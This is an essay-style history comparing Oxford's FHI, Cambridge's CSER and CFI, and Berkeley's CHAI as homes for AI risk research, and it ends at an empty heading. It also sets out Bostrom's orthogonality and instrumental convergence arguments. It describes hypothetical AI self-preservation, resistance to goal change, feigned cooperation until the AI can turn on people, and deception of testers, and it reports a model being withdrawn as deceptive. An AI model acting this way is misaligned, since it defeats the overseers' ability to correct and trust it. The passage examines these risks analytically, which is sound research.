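# Philosophy departments and computer science departments as homes for AI risk research: Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley

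## What a host department decides, and the centres compared

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophe or human extinction, and of how to prevent it. Its first university home was an institute that opened in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005. Cambridge followed with two centres, led largely from the humanities, in 2012 and 2016. In August 2016 a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a fourth centre inside a laboratory that does mainstream AI research. The centres shared a concern and, to a surprising degree, people and money, but they did not all share a host department. The host is the faculty or department that employs a centre's staff, approves its posts and handles its money. It is one possible reason why computer scientists took up the problem in only some of these places.

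### The problem and its vocabulary

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) argues in *About* that AI researchers design machines to achieve objectives, and will probably end up with machines that are more capable than people across a wide range of them. On this argument, people cannot predict the solutions such machines will find, and some of those solutions may do irreversible harm. CHAI calls this the problem of control.

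Alignment is the technical part of the subject, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and it already arises in practice. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI, says he first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it, though it remains in use. He thinks it makes people picture a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers out of reach, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). AI risk research also includes forecasting, law, international politics and the ethics of extinction, and much of that work doesn't require a computer scientist.

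Nearly all current AI systems are built with machine learning. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the system does well on examples or scores highly at a task, rather than writing the rules the system follows. The result can work without anyone knowing how. Russell (2023) writes in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* that a trained network performs its task "according to unknown principles", and gives the board game Go as an example. CHAI researchers and their collaborators beat Go programs of superhuman strength with a crude strategy that a human opponent could easily counter. A philosopher might well predict that such flaws exist, but finding one takes somebody who can train an opponent against the program, and in universities such people mostly work in computer science and engineering departments.

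### The four centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years, with money from James Martin. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy hosted it from the start until it closed on 16 April 2024. By its own account, FHI drew its staff from philosophy, computer science, mathematics, economics and other fields.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge dates from 2012. Its founders were Huw Price, then the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For some time it was mainly a plan and a network, since its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us* page. It is still active, and its director, Sonja Amadae, is a professor of international and global history.

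The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) began with a ten-year grant of about £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, named Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as its leaders and listed partner groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. CFI opened in October 2016. Since November 2023, CFI and CSER have belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the University of Cambridge set up to unite three of its established research centres.

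Russell launched CHAI on 29 August 2016, going by the date on its announcement, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The center sits within the Berkeley AI Research Lab and has affiliated faculty at several other universities. It is still active, and invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, in June 2026.

### What the host controls

A centre inside a university usually has no legal existence of its own, so it cannot sign an employment contract or hold a bank account. The host does both on its behalf, which gives the host a say in the centre's hiring and spending.

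Researchers feel the host department's control first in appointments. The host approves a post and its grade, and its members may sit on the panel that fills it. Much of what outsiders know about how this worked at Oxford comes from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a long-serving FHI researcher who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. In the early years, he writes, FHI had to choose researchers whose work would make sense to the outside faculty members on its panels. Later it found senior people from disciplines other than philosophy nearly impossible to hire, and people without a conventional academic record hardly easier. A faculty might understandably hesitate, because philosophers are poorly placed to judge a computer scientist's publications and a senior post is a long commitment for whoever has to honour it. Whatever the motive, these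 limits made it harder to staff a centre that wanted to do technical work.

Departments also admit doctoral students and decide who may supervise them. A centre without that power can fund students but must rely on a department for the degree. FHI did roughly this from 2018, when it began to fund Oxford doctoral students whose work was close to its own and who were taking degrees in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine, zoology and other subjects. At Berkeley the route is much more direct. According to her entry in CHAI's *Our People*, anyone who wanted to work with Emma Pierson, an assistant professor of computer science, from autumn 2025 should apply to the university and mention her name.

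The host department also controls a centre's access to its funding. A funder makes the grant to the university, and the host has to accept it, open an account and authorise the spending. FHI's administrators had a joke unit of work, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, that was the actual effort it took to get one small grant released within the Faculty of Philosophy after the funder and the university had both approved it. This is a single grant described by an aggrieved witness, so it is weak evidence. A larger grant provides better evidence. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, awarded FHI £13.3 million, which came from what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of it stayed unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped hiring altogether. Research grants mostly pay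 for salaries, so a centre can do little with the money if its host will not create the posts.

A host also judges what its people publish, and the two disciplines value different kinds of publication. Philosophers build a reputation on journal articles and books, often with a single author. Machine learning researchers build theirs on papers at peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where reviewers reject most submissions and reply within months. These papers are close enough in standing to journal articles that Russell lists papers from the ICML proceedings under "Journal Articles" in CHAI's 2023 report. A philosopher on an appointment panel may never have heard of ICML, and a machine learning panel may not know how to assess a monograph.

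FHI's early output followed the philosophical pattern. Between November 2005 and July 2007, with three salaried researchers besides its director, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg recalls that its members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, sometimes on topics they thought less important, to pay the bills. FHI's culture played down credentials and mainstream acceptance, so writing such papers was a concession to its surroundings and its funders.

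CHAI used the kind of publication its discipline rewards to persuade other researchers. Its researchers sent most of their papers to the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, and said they did so because they wanted their approach to become normal practice in the field rather than staying within a small AI safety community. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) adds that he and his colleagues believe these papers helped make AI safety respectable. This is the centre's opinion of its own work, and it needs checking against what machine learning researchers thought.

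The form of publication also affects which arguments a researcher can make. A conference paper runs to about ten pages and generally needs a theorem or an experiment. A book has room for a long chain of premises, including several that nobody can yet test. Around 2010, most of the case for worrying about AI rested on such chains, and it would have done badly as a conference submission from any department.

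### A fellow and a professor

Research fellows at FHI, which was in a British humanities faculty, had fixed-term contracts of two or three years. Sandberg guesses that the institute offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. He defends the short contracts because they let FHI take a chance on unusual people who might not work out, at a university where dismissing anyone was close to impossible. Fellows could spend nearly all day on research, and on stranger questions than most departments would tolerate. But a fellow with two years left cannot promise a student four years of supervision, and will be looking for another job before a long project is finished.

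The other is a tenured professor of computer science in the United States, whom the university can dismiss only for serious cause. Such a professor works as a principal investigator, who holds grants, runs a group and can take doctoral students. Russell, for example, had been at Berkeley for decades before CHAI opened, had chaired his department, and had co-written the standard textbook on AI. In remarks at the launch, which the Future of Life Institute published, he spoke of finding doctoral students and postdocs and starting to train the researchers who would continue the work. By April 2022 CHAI had nine faculty investigators and roughly 25 doctoral students. These students stay a long time. Adam Gleave, who worked on the Go attack, was at CHAI from 2017 to 2023, as long as two or three consecutive FHI contracts.

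A tenured professor can change subject without the agreement of an appointment panel. This is probably the most important difference between the two, and it has little to do with philosophy or computer science as such. The professor's students are less free, because to get jobs they need conference papers that other computer scientists will recognise.

The contrast therefore does not separate the effects of discipline from those of rank and country. Price held a senior chair in philosophy at Cambridge and had job security that no FHI fellow had. Postdocs in American computer science departments, including CHAI's own, also work on short contracts. CHAI does not rely on its host for everything, either. It is funded mainly by gifts, and Russell's assistant there is employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an outside organisation that supports such research, rather than by the university.

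### Where the simple picture fails

At all three universities, the host department signed the contracts, but its discipline was only a loose guide to who worked at a centre. Philosophers were probably a minority at FHI by its later years. Its largest team worked on the governance of AI under Allan Dafoe, a political scientist. Another team worked on biological risks, and FHI had hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. FHI staff also published at AI conferences, partly to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety contained any real science. At Cambridge, only one of CSER's three founders was a philosopher, and a machine learning researcher helped to lead CFI from the start. At Berkeley, CHAI's faculty has included the psychologists Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo, and in 2020 Russell taught a graduate course with professors of economics and philosophy.

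The centres were also connected through their researchers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose doctorate is in genomics, ran research programmes at FHI, became CSER's founding executive director and then helped develop CFI, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. Bostrom and Russell each led one of CFI's partner groups. Russell gave the keynote at an FHI conference in Oxford in 2013, three years before CHAI existed. Gleave studied in Ghahramani's group at Cambridge before going to Berkeley. Michael Cohen, listed among FHI's staff in Sandberg's history, took his doctorate at Oxford under the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne and then joined CHAI as a postdoc.

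Some of the centres also have funders in common. Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder and also sponsors CHAI. The Leverhulme Trust funds CFI and supports CHAI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded researchers at FHI in 2015 and also sponsors CHAI. CSER had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Andrew Critch, a part-time research scientist at CHAI, helps to support that fund.

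The comparison supports only limited conclusions about causes, partly because the centres are not independent of one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, which arises when societies that have borrowed from one another are counted as separate pieces of evidence. Two of the four centres, which are spread across three universities, share a founder, and Russell knew the Oxford work before he started his own centre. Berkeley's centre also differed in several ways at once. It had a computer science host, a tenured founder in the technical field, an American university and a start date eleven years after Oxford's, by which time machine learning had become a much larger and more successful field. Any of these might explain why its work was more technical, and four cases are too few to separate them by counting.

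The connections do help the comparison by holding some things roughly constant. Open Philanthropy funded work at both FHI and CHAI, so access to that funder cannot by itself explain why the two turned out differently, although the size and terms of the grants still might. People who worked under more than one host show what the same person could do in each. The nearest thing to an experiment came in 2021, when FHI's governance team left Oxford and continued working on the same subject as an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg reports that the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions and has had great success since. But public interest in AI rose steeply soon afterwards, so a team on that subject might have prospered almost anywhere that let it hire.

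## 2005–2014: AI risk finds its first university home in Oxford philosophy

FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy because its founder, Nick Bostrom, already worked there. He had studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI in Gothenburg, then physics and computational neuroscience, and had earned a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics. He held a postdoctoral fellowship in the Oxford faculty from 2003 to 2005, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. By then he had written about several existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently spoil its prospects, and had included machine intelligence among them.

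The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom learned of Martin's plan to fund future-minded research at Oxford from Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who shared Bostrom's interest in human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's minds and bodies. Bostrom put his case to the university's development office. According to FHI legend, he also enthralled Martin at a donors' dinner, though Bostrom can no longer recall which dinner happened when. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. FHI received a small part of this, about £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 by Sandberg's figures.

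Savulescu also directed the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had opened in 2003. FHI shared offices with it in Littlegate House in central Oxford, and Sandberg describes FHI as incubating inside and alongside the Uehiro Centre. Practical ethicists already wrote academic papers about enhancement, so the new institute had colleagues and a respectable subject from the start.

AI researchers had little interest in such an institute. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers did not expect AI to advance quickly, and that people at FHI were unusual in thinking the most radical possibilities worth examining. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who did worry about them, worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit. None of this shows that a computer science department would have refused FHI. The institute was in philosophy because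 Bostrom had a post there.

### Papers that academics would recognise

FHI hired nobody specifically to work on AI in its early years. Anders Sandberg, one of its first hires, had a doctorate in computational neuroscience. At his interview in July 2005, held in a faculty room named after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he explained some neuroscience to the faculty staff assessing him and mentioned that he could design websites. Other early fellows worked on the ethics of enhancement, theoretical ethics, and decisions under risk.

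FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI and the Uehiro Centre ran the Oxford part, which dealt with cognitive enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory or attention. According to Sandberg, the researchers tried to deliver what the grant required while keeping some time for the questions they cared about most.

This arrangement produced 88 papers, chapters and books between November 2005 and July 2007, and FHI had another 32 papers in preparation. Sandberg calls human enhancement a major focus of the first few years but gives no figure for its share of the publications. The nearest available numbers, from Sotala (2011), *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, cover 2008 to 2010. Two of the three books that FHI highlighted for that period were the hardback and paperback of the same volume, *Human Enhancement*. Its 22 highlighted journal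 articles had 59 citations on Google Scholar, including self-citations, and a single paper on cognitive enhancement received 39 of the 59. A draft of that paper had been online since 2006, which gave it more time to collect citations, but no other article had more than five.

Bostrom and Sandberg had been enthusiasts for enhancement since the 1990s, long before Oxford employed either of them, so the faculty was not solely responsible for this emphasis, though the pressure to write recognisably academic papers was real. Funding also mattered. Sandberg quotes someone inside the institute who attributed its scattered output to a shortage of unrestricted money, which forced it to chase academic grants for less relevant work. A large unrestricted donation might have changed what FHI studied without any change of department.

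FHI's hiring record is better evidence of its host's influence. In 2010 the institute chose Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher of mind, from more than 170 applicants for a research post. He left after about a year for an ordinary philosophy job. This was a good career move, and much easier for a fellow at a philosophy institute than a move into machine learning.

Sotala's comparison also gives some idea of what Oxford added. The Singularity Institute took in $628,000 in 2009, and a reader of Sotala's post put FHI's budget at about $711,000 for roughly the same year. Over the three years, the institute listed 15 papers, which together had one citation. The gap partly reflects different aims, since the institute put much of its effort into other work, including a series of blog essays by Yudkowsky that ran to about a million words. Still, FHI published where academics would see its work, and could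 later do the same for AI risk.

### The chapter that outgrew its book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, which he published in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Meanwhile, FHI was winding down its work on enhancement. Sandberg says that AI and other catastrophic risks looked more urgent, and that the academic debate about enhancement had by then settled into fixed positions.

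A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote papers of its own. In January 2011 the institute held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first explicitly on AI, and gave attendees an early manuscript of the book. Demis Hassabis spoke there for DeepMind, which he had just co-founded. FHI also surveyed participants about when machines might match people. A second conference followed in December 2012, alongside the annual meeting of researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities. They were a small community outside the mainstream of machine learning.

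Stuart Armstrong joined in September 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, both as technical researchers on AI safety. The Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created, was then starting another programme on future technology under Bostrom, worth £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. So neither the faculty nor its panels kept technical people out at this stage. However, two fellows without doctoral students or a group of programmers could do mathematics and write arguments, but not the work of a computer science laboratory.

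### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom published the core of his argument two years before the book, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*. The paper defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The name comes from geometry. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, an agent's position on one axis does not fix its position on the other.

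The argument depends largely on Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent that is intelligent in this sense searches for the plans that best serve its goal. The search works the same way whether the goal is to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach, so a highly intelligent agent could pursue either. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

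This is a claim about what is possible, so a single benevolent superintelligence would not refute it. Refuting it would take a good argument that planning ability, beyond some level, forces an agent to acquire certain goals or to give up a large class of them. The claim doesn't establish how likely a real machine is to have a harmful goal, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply engineers could easily install a goal of their choice.

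Moral philosophers have a candidate for such an argument. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, a 2014 post on Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal scholar John Danaher discusses it as the major philosophical objection. Suppose there are moral truths, and that anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them. A sufficiently intelligent machine would presumably discover these truths and then behave well.

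Bostrom's quickest answer is David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate action without a desire, so a machine could know what is right and not care. He adds that even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its structure might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire.

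Bostrom then borrows an example from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, in whose house both he and Sandberg had lodged. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains as anyone would, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. If full rationality requires sensitivity to moral reasons, a machine might be less than fully rational and still be very good at achieving its goals.

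This reply protects the thesis by using "intelligence" in a narrow sense, but the word must then keep that sense in every later step of the argument.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The thesis is meant to show that some of a machine's behaviour can be predicted even if its final goal could be almost anything. Bostrom credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who had written of "basic drives" in advanced AI systems.

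Bostrom discusses five such aims. One is self-preservation, since an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists. Another is keeping its goals unchanged, because an agent judges its options by the goals it has now, and a future self with different goals would work for something else. Bostrom thinks that for software, which can copy itself, preserving its goals matters more than the survival of any particular copy. The other three are better reasoning, better technology, and more resources, because matter and energy are useful for nearly everything.

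He illustrates why an agent might seek more resources with the example of one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips, which seems a modest and safe aim. Suppose the agent has made them and is 99.9999% sure that it counted correctly. Another check would raise that figure slightly. If the agent maximises the expected achievement of its goal, and checking uses up nothing it cares about, then checking is better than stopping. The same holds after every check, and extra resources allow more checks. The result depends on both conditions, so an agent that stopped once it was sure enough, or that put some value on leaving the world alone, would not behave this way.

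Bostrom himself lists many of the other exceptions. An agent might change its own goals if potential partners could inspect them and would only trust an agent with different ones. An agent with access to reliable expert advice might have little use for more intelligence of its own. He also concedes that when several powerful agents compete, strategic considerations complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands.

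Unlike orthogonality, instrumental convergence is a claim about what tends to be useful, and it yields predictions about what capable agents will tend to do, so experience can count against it. It would be undermined if someone showed that, for most goals a machine might plausibly have, seizing resources or resisting changes brings no benefit or has drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. It would also be undermined if capable systems were seen regularly ignoring obvious opportunities to do these things, even when taking them would serve their goals. A few counterexamples would not be enough, because the thesis is only about many agents and a wide range of situations.

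In 2012 Bostrom argued informally, without a theorem, that each aim would be useful, and he left open how common the exceptions would be. This vagueness has bothered later philosophers. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* examines the reasoning using an imaginary agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown, and questions whether the predictions follow. Others have tried to replace the informal argument with theorems about agents seeking power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad disputes how far these theorems support the conclusion that AI may soon threaten humanity.

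### From the two theses to catastrophe

*Superintelligence* is a long book, and Brundage (2015), in a review for the journal *Futures*, divides it roughly as its subtitle does, into ways that superintelligence might arrive, the dangers, and strategies for dealing with them. By "superintelligence" Bostrom means a system that vastly exceeds human ability in virtually every area. Danaher's reconstruction in Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) rests the central argument on three theses. With the assumption that someone builds such a machine, it runs as follows:

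1. People build a machine superintelligence.
2. The first one, because it is first, could gain a decisive advantage over every rival and be in a position to shape the future.
3. Its final goal could be almost anything (orthogonality).
4. Whatever that goal is, the machine will probably have reason to acquire resources and remove threats (instrumental convergence).
5. Human beings are made of usable resources, and may also be a threat.
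6. So, by default, the outcome is likely to be an existential catastrophe.

The word "default" makes the conclusion conditional. Bostrom describes what to expect if nobody finds a way to control the machine or give it suitable goals, and the last part of his book is about how people might do so. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), which maps the book's reasoning, words the conclusion even more cautiously, as "a plausible *default* outcome" of an intelligence explosion, a rapid climb to superintelligence.

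The premise about the first machine's advantage is a forecast. It depends on facts about computing, economics and the speed of progress, which conceptual analysis cannot supply. If several systems of similar strength were developed at about the same time, the argument would have to be reworked.

The argument also has a gap between its third premise and its conclusion. That a machine *could* have any goal does not make a dangerous goal likely. Bostrom fills the gap by claiming that it is probably easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi than one with humanlike values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, when people pictured a programmer writing the goal down. It is less obviously right for systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing, although such learning does not guarantee human values either. Supporters of the argument now separate what is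 possible from what is likely. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, presents orthogonality as a thesis about what is possible in principle, and adds that current methods can in practice produce a very wide variety of goals that researchers struggle to predict or shape. The argument depends mostly on this second claim, which needs evidence from real systems.

The best-known published objection to the argument as a whole comes partly from inside FHI. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, Vincent Müller, who had helped to run the institute's AI conferences, and Michael Cannon say that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the claim about an uncontrollable superintelligence assumes general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes the ability to think about one's own goals and revise them. Orthogonality assumes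 only instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal well. If they are right, the premises cannot be combined. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider its goal of making paperclips, and one with only instrumental intelligence might never escape human control.

A reply can be drawn from Bostrom's 2012 paper. He chose the narrow sense because he wanted to know what systems would do, and he warned that a system can fail demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful. On this reading, every premise uses the narrow sense. A machine would need to plan better than people, which includes predicting how they reason about right and wrong, but it can predict that reasoning without being moved by it. The ability to reflect would not necessarily help either, because a machine that asked whether to change its goal would judge by the goal it already had and would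 usually decide to keep it.

The reply seems to make the argument logically valid. It leaves Müller and Cannon with the substantial question of whether planning skill alone, without the wider abilities people use to rethink their aims, could ever be enough to overpower humanity. Neither side can settle that question by defining terms.

### What argument could do before there were machines

Bostrom names three ways to predict how a superintelligence would behave. The first is to look at the goal its designers meant to give it, assuming they are competent. The second, for a machine made by copying a human brain, is to look at the person whose brain was copied. The third is to ask what would be useful to nearly any agent, which is possible even with almost no knowledge of the machine. In 2012 nobody had a design or a brain copy to examine, so only the third method could be used, and a philosopher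 was as well placed to use it as anyone.

The orthogonality thesis undermines the common assumption that a very intelligent being would also be wise or kind, and it does so without needing any evidence about machines. Bostrom also used instrumental convergence to warn that a machine might cooperate with people only while cooperation served its goal, and turn on them once it expected to do better without them. Good behaviour in one situation would then be poor evidence about behaviour in another. Engineers could take this as practical advice about testing long before they had anything to test.

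The same warning makes the argument harder to check. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares it to sceptical theism in the philosophy of religion. Sceptical theists say that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons that people cannot see. If a machine's good behaviour is likewise no evidence that it is safe, it is hard to say what would be. Researchers can avoid this problem only by finding another way to learn what a system is aiming at, such as examining its internal workings, and they need an actual system to do that.

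Conceptual work also could not establish whether advanced AI would have final goals at all. Bostrom's theses concern agents, and Eric Drexler, an engineer who joined FHI in 2011, later argued that much useful AI need not be an agent of that kind. Conceptual work could not show how often training produces dangerous goals or whether a proposed safeguard works, either.

FHI's technical researchers tried to design safeguards, mostly in theory. In 2010 Armstrong proposed utility indifference, a mathematical scheme for making a machine indifferent to certain events, such as being switched off. It appeared in the institute's series of technical reports, which Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* describes as a home for work "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" to go to a journal. Bostrom's paper on machine motivation, which refers to Hume and Parfit, by contrast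 appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* after review by three anonymous referees.

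## From 2012: Cambridge builds centres led from the humanities

In 2011 Huw Price shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn said he now spent much of his time persuading people to pay more attention to the risk from AI, as Hebden (2015) recounts in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*. He said that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price told the University of Cambridge's news service that he was intrigued to hear this from someone so well established in the industry.

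Price moved from Sydney to a chair at Cambridge and introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, who had a long-standing interest in catastrophe. In a 2003 book, Rees had put the chance of civilisation ending this century as high as one in two, according to Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*. The three agreed to set up CSER when Tallinn was in Cambridge to give a public lecture. Their website went up in June 2012. Under Rees's influence, the project soon covered synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well as AI.

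FHI had tried to earn academic respect by publishing, whereas CSER's founders already had plenty and used it. Price thought the subject's air of science fiction was itself a danger, because it kept serious people from investigating risks that might be real. The founders recruited eminent advisers, which Price told Hebden was a deliberate effort to counter any impression of flakiness. Whitehead counted 26 scientists who had signed up, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the economist Partha Dasgupta. By 2015 Price believed that AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic, partly thanks to CSER. CSER's effect is hard to isolate, since Bostrom's book had come out the year before and leading AI developers had begun to voice similar worries.

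### Finding a host

The founders announced CSER in November 2012 without premises or long-term funding. Price then contacted FHI about applying for grants together. In January 2013 the two centres asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Bostrom, Price, Rees and Dasgupta as principal investigators. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a progress report from mid-2013, the bid had passed two rounds. Winning the grant would have let CSER hire a full team the following spring. The bid evidently failed, because in April 2015 CSER was still waiting for its first three postdocs.

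Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of FHI, an institute in Oxford's philosophy faculty, kept the project going in the meantime. Hebden dates his arrival to November 2012, though he seems to have helped informally at first and become acting manager of the Cambridge centre only in 2013. Tallinn's seed donation paid for lectures, workshops, grant-writing and part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. The money for his time went to FHI, which could then hire part-time staff to cover for him.

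In 2013 Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER and give it logistical support. CRASSH exists for projects that cross faculty boundaries, and unlike Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy it had no single discipline to protect. But it also had no doctoral programme, so it could not offer CSER research students in computer science or any other field. Price later said that the much larger bid for CFI could not have succeeded without CRASSH's "vision and expertise". Such praise is common in press releases, but CRASSH did take on two unusual centres within about three years, the second with partners at three other universities.

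CRASSH did not bring CSER any money. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people wrongly assumed a university would pay for a centre with famous founders. CSER's early activity therefore consisted largely of bringing experts together, which is cheap. At a CSER seminar in early 2015, two scientists from outside the centre argued about experiments that had made a bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch multiplied the small chance of a laboratory accident by the enormous death toll of a pandemic, and concluded that a year of such work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had worked on the original study, replied that without such research nobody could tell whether to spend millions preparing for a natural outbreak.

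### A ten-year grant for a wider subject

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues developed the proposal for CFI at CSER and won the Leverhulme grant in December 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh said then that CFI would keep the long-term safety of AI at its core but would have a broader remit than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk, including nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. He valued the length of the grant most, because ten years of funding might persuade talented people that they could make a career in the field.

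CFI was one of the Leverhulme Trust's first four research centres, and the only one led by a philosopher. The others covered forensic science, new materials and climate change. The Trust expected CFI to develop an interdisciplinary field on the long-term impacts of AI (Leverhulme Trust, 2016), work that doesn't require building an AI system.

Price became CFI's academic director, with Ghahramani, Cambridge's professor of information engineering, as his deputy. Stephen Cave, a writer and philosopher by training, joined as executive director in July 2016. Murray Shanahan led the partner group at Imperial, Bostrom the one at Oxford and Russell the one at Berkeley. Russell had a part in the Cambridge grant almost nine months before he launched CHAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the money to create only about ten new postdoctoral posts across all the sites. CSER and FHI also shared a separate project,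 the Strategic AI Research Centre, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

At one point CFI had ten projects, most spread over more than one institution. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* lists some on technical questions, such as how to align AI reliably with human values and how to make the decisions of machine learning systems understandable. Others concerned democracy or the stories people tell about AI. So alignment was part of CFI's plan from early on, although Cambridge became better known for other things.

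### Malicious uses, and two kinds of worry

CSER's most widely noticed report on AI came out of a collaboration with Oxford. In February 2017 Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. A year later they and 24 co-authors, including staff of the AI company OpenAI, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The report covers only technology that existed or seemed plausible within about five years, and it leaves out accidents and superintelligence.

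*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make some new ones possible, and make attacks in general more precise and harder to trace. One example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message tailored to one victim. This works better than mass email but takes more time. A system that could research victims and write to them automatically would let criminals send tailored messages in bulk. The paper also covered similar cases in physical security and politics. In one invented scenario, assassins get a bomb into a ministry by hiding it in a cleaning robot that looks like the ministry's own. The bomb explodes when the robot recognises the minister's face.

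The report combined expert discussion with published demonstrations. It is difficult to score as a forecast because it gave no probabilities and its expectations held only if nobody developed adequate defences. Its recommendations were more concrete. For instance, it suggested that AI researchers borrow practices from computer security and consider assessing the risks of some work before publishing it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible malicious uses. The report may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI staff had helped to write it and perhaps already held those views.

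Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh addressed a quarrel among researchers in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. One camp studied present problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, while the other worried about mass unemployment or machines more capable than people. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the split did harm because work on making systems robust and understandable could serve both camps, and the rules and institutions that governments set up for today's AI would affect how they dealt with later systems.

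The comment contains no data and doesn't show that the same research usually serves both purposes. A technique that explains why a bank's software refused a loan may be useless on a system that is trying to deceive the people testing it. Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of CFI questioned the division itself in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They pointed out that people who call an issue "long-term" may mean that it involves more advanced AI, has lasting effects, is less certain, or is more extreme. An issue can have one of these features without the others. Someone might think an extreme risk is quite close, for example, and the usual labels would misclassify their view.

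### Stories about machines

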